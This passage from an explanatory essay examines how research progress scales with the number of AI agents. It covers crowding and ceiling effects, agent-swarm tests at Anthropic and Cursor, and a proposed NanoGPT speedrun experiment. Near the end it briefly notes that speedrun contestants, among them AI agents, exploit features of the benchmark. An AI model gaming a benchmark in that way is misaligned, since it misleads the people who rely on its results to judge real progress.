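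Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an experiment at NTT Research in which performance peaked at a certain number of agents and then declined as more were added. No λ above zero can produce a decline. A company that knew where the peak was could leave the extra agents idle, so in practice the peak would act as Trammell's ceiling.

Two other projects tested how to organise agents rather than how many to use. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, while a separate agent decided which reports were valid and new. The company compared them with its usual method, in which agents work in parallel without talking to each other. The programming company Cursor first had a swarm build a web browser, which worked as a proof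 of concept but fell far short of polished software. Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that Cursor then retried a task that the old swarm had failed, rebuilding the SQLite database program from its documentation alone, to see how much its swarm engineering had improved.

Tests like these are about μ, because they show what better tools do to a fixed or similar workforce. But finding flaws is easy to divide among projects, and a database's documentation specifies in advance what the finished program should do. Research on new training methods has neither advantage. At a much larger scale, many people credit a swarm of reportedly 10,000 agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to the introduction to Naam's essay. This shows that a problem at the frontier can occupy that many agents, but not how many were needed, because nobody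 has reported running the same problem with 100.

### A test on training efficiency

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. For the problem, Trammell suggests making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. The test would show at what point extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Repeating it with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves.

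In the NanoGPT "speedrun", a public competition, contestants try to train a model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. METR (2026) recommends such competitions because a long history of human entries gives a rough idea of how much work each gain took. By April 2026, AI agents had produced four of the recent entries. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* adds that contestants fully document every record, including the design of the model and the time taken.

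Trammell stresses that the experiment must separate crowding from the growing difficulty of further improvements. This is hard over a fixed period because a larger group gets further and so meets harder problems. Suppose that λ is 0.6 at every scale and that β is 0.5, close to the Stockfish estimate. If one agent makes training 10 per cent more efficient in a week, then under the law of motion 100 agents will make it 3.1 times as efficient, and 10,000 agents 176 times. Comparing growth in the logarithm of efficiency gives an apparent exponent of 0.54 for 100 agents and 0.43 for 10,000. The exponent seems to fall as the group grows, as it would near a ceiling, although the crowding exponent λ has not changed.

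Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same target avoids this. Every group faces the same increase in difficulty, so under the law of motion the time is proportional to N^(−λ), whatever β is. In the example, 100 agents would reach a target 16 times as fast as one agent, and 10,000 agents 250 times as fast. If there is a ceiling, the time will stop falling once the group reaches it.

The experimenter also has to decide how to allocate computing power. If every group shares the same processors, the experiment estimates the product λα, which reflects scarce compute as well as crowding. If each agent gets its own eight processors, the experiment estimates an exponent on labour and compute together, and 10,000 agents need 80,000 processors.

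A good result on the NanoGPT speedrun might still not apply to leading AI systems. The speedrun leaves out effects that appear only at large scale, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* warns that contestants also exploit features of the benchmark. Speedrun training runs are short, so agents can do many rounds of trial and error in a day. Training a leading system takes much longer, which probably lowers the ceiling on progress for the same number of agents.

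The paper behind Trammell's article suggests a cheaper approach, which is to use the competition's past records to check whether each improvement works without the earlier ones. If most do, separate teams could have found them at the same time, and the ceiling on gains from adding agents is high. If many depend on earlier ones, contestants probably had to find them in order, and adding agents would not have helped much.
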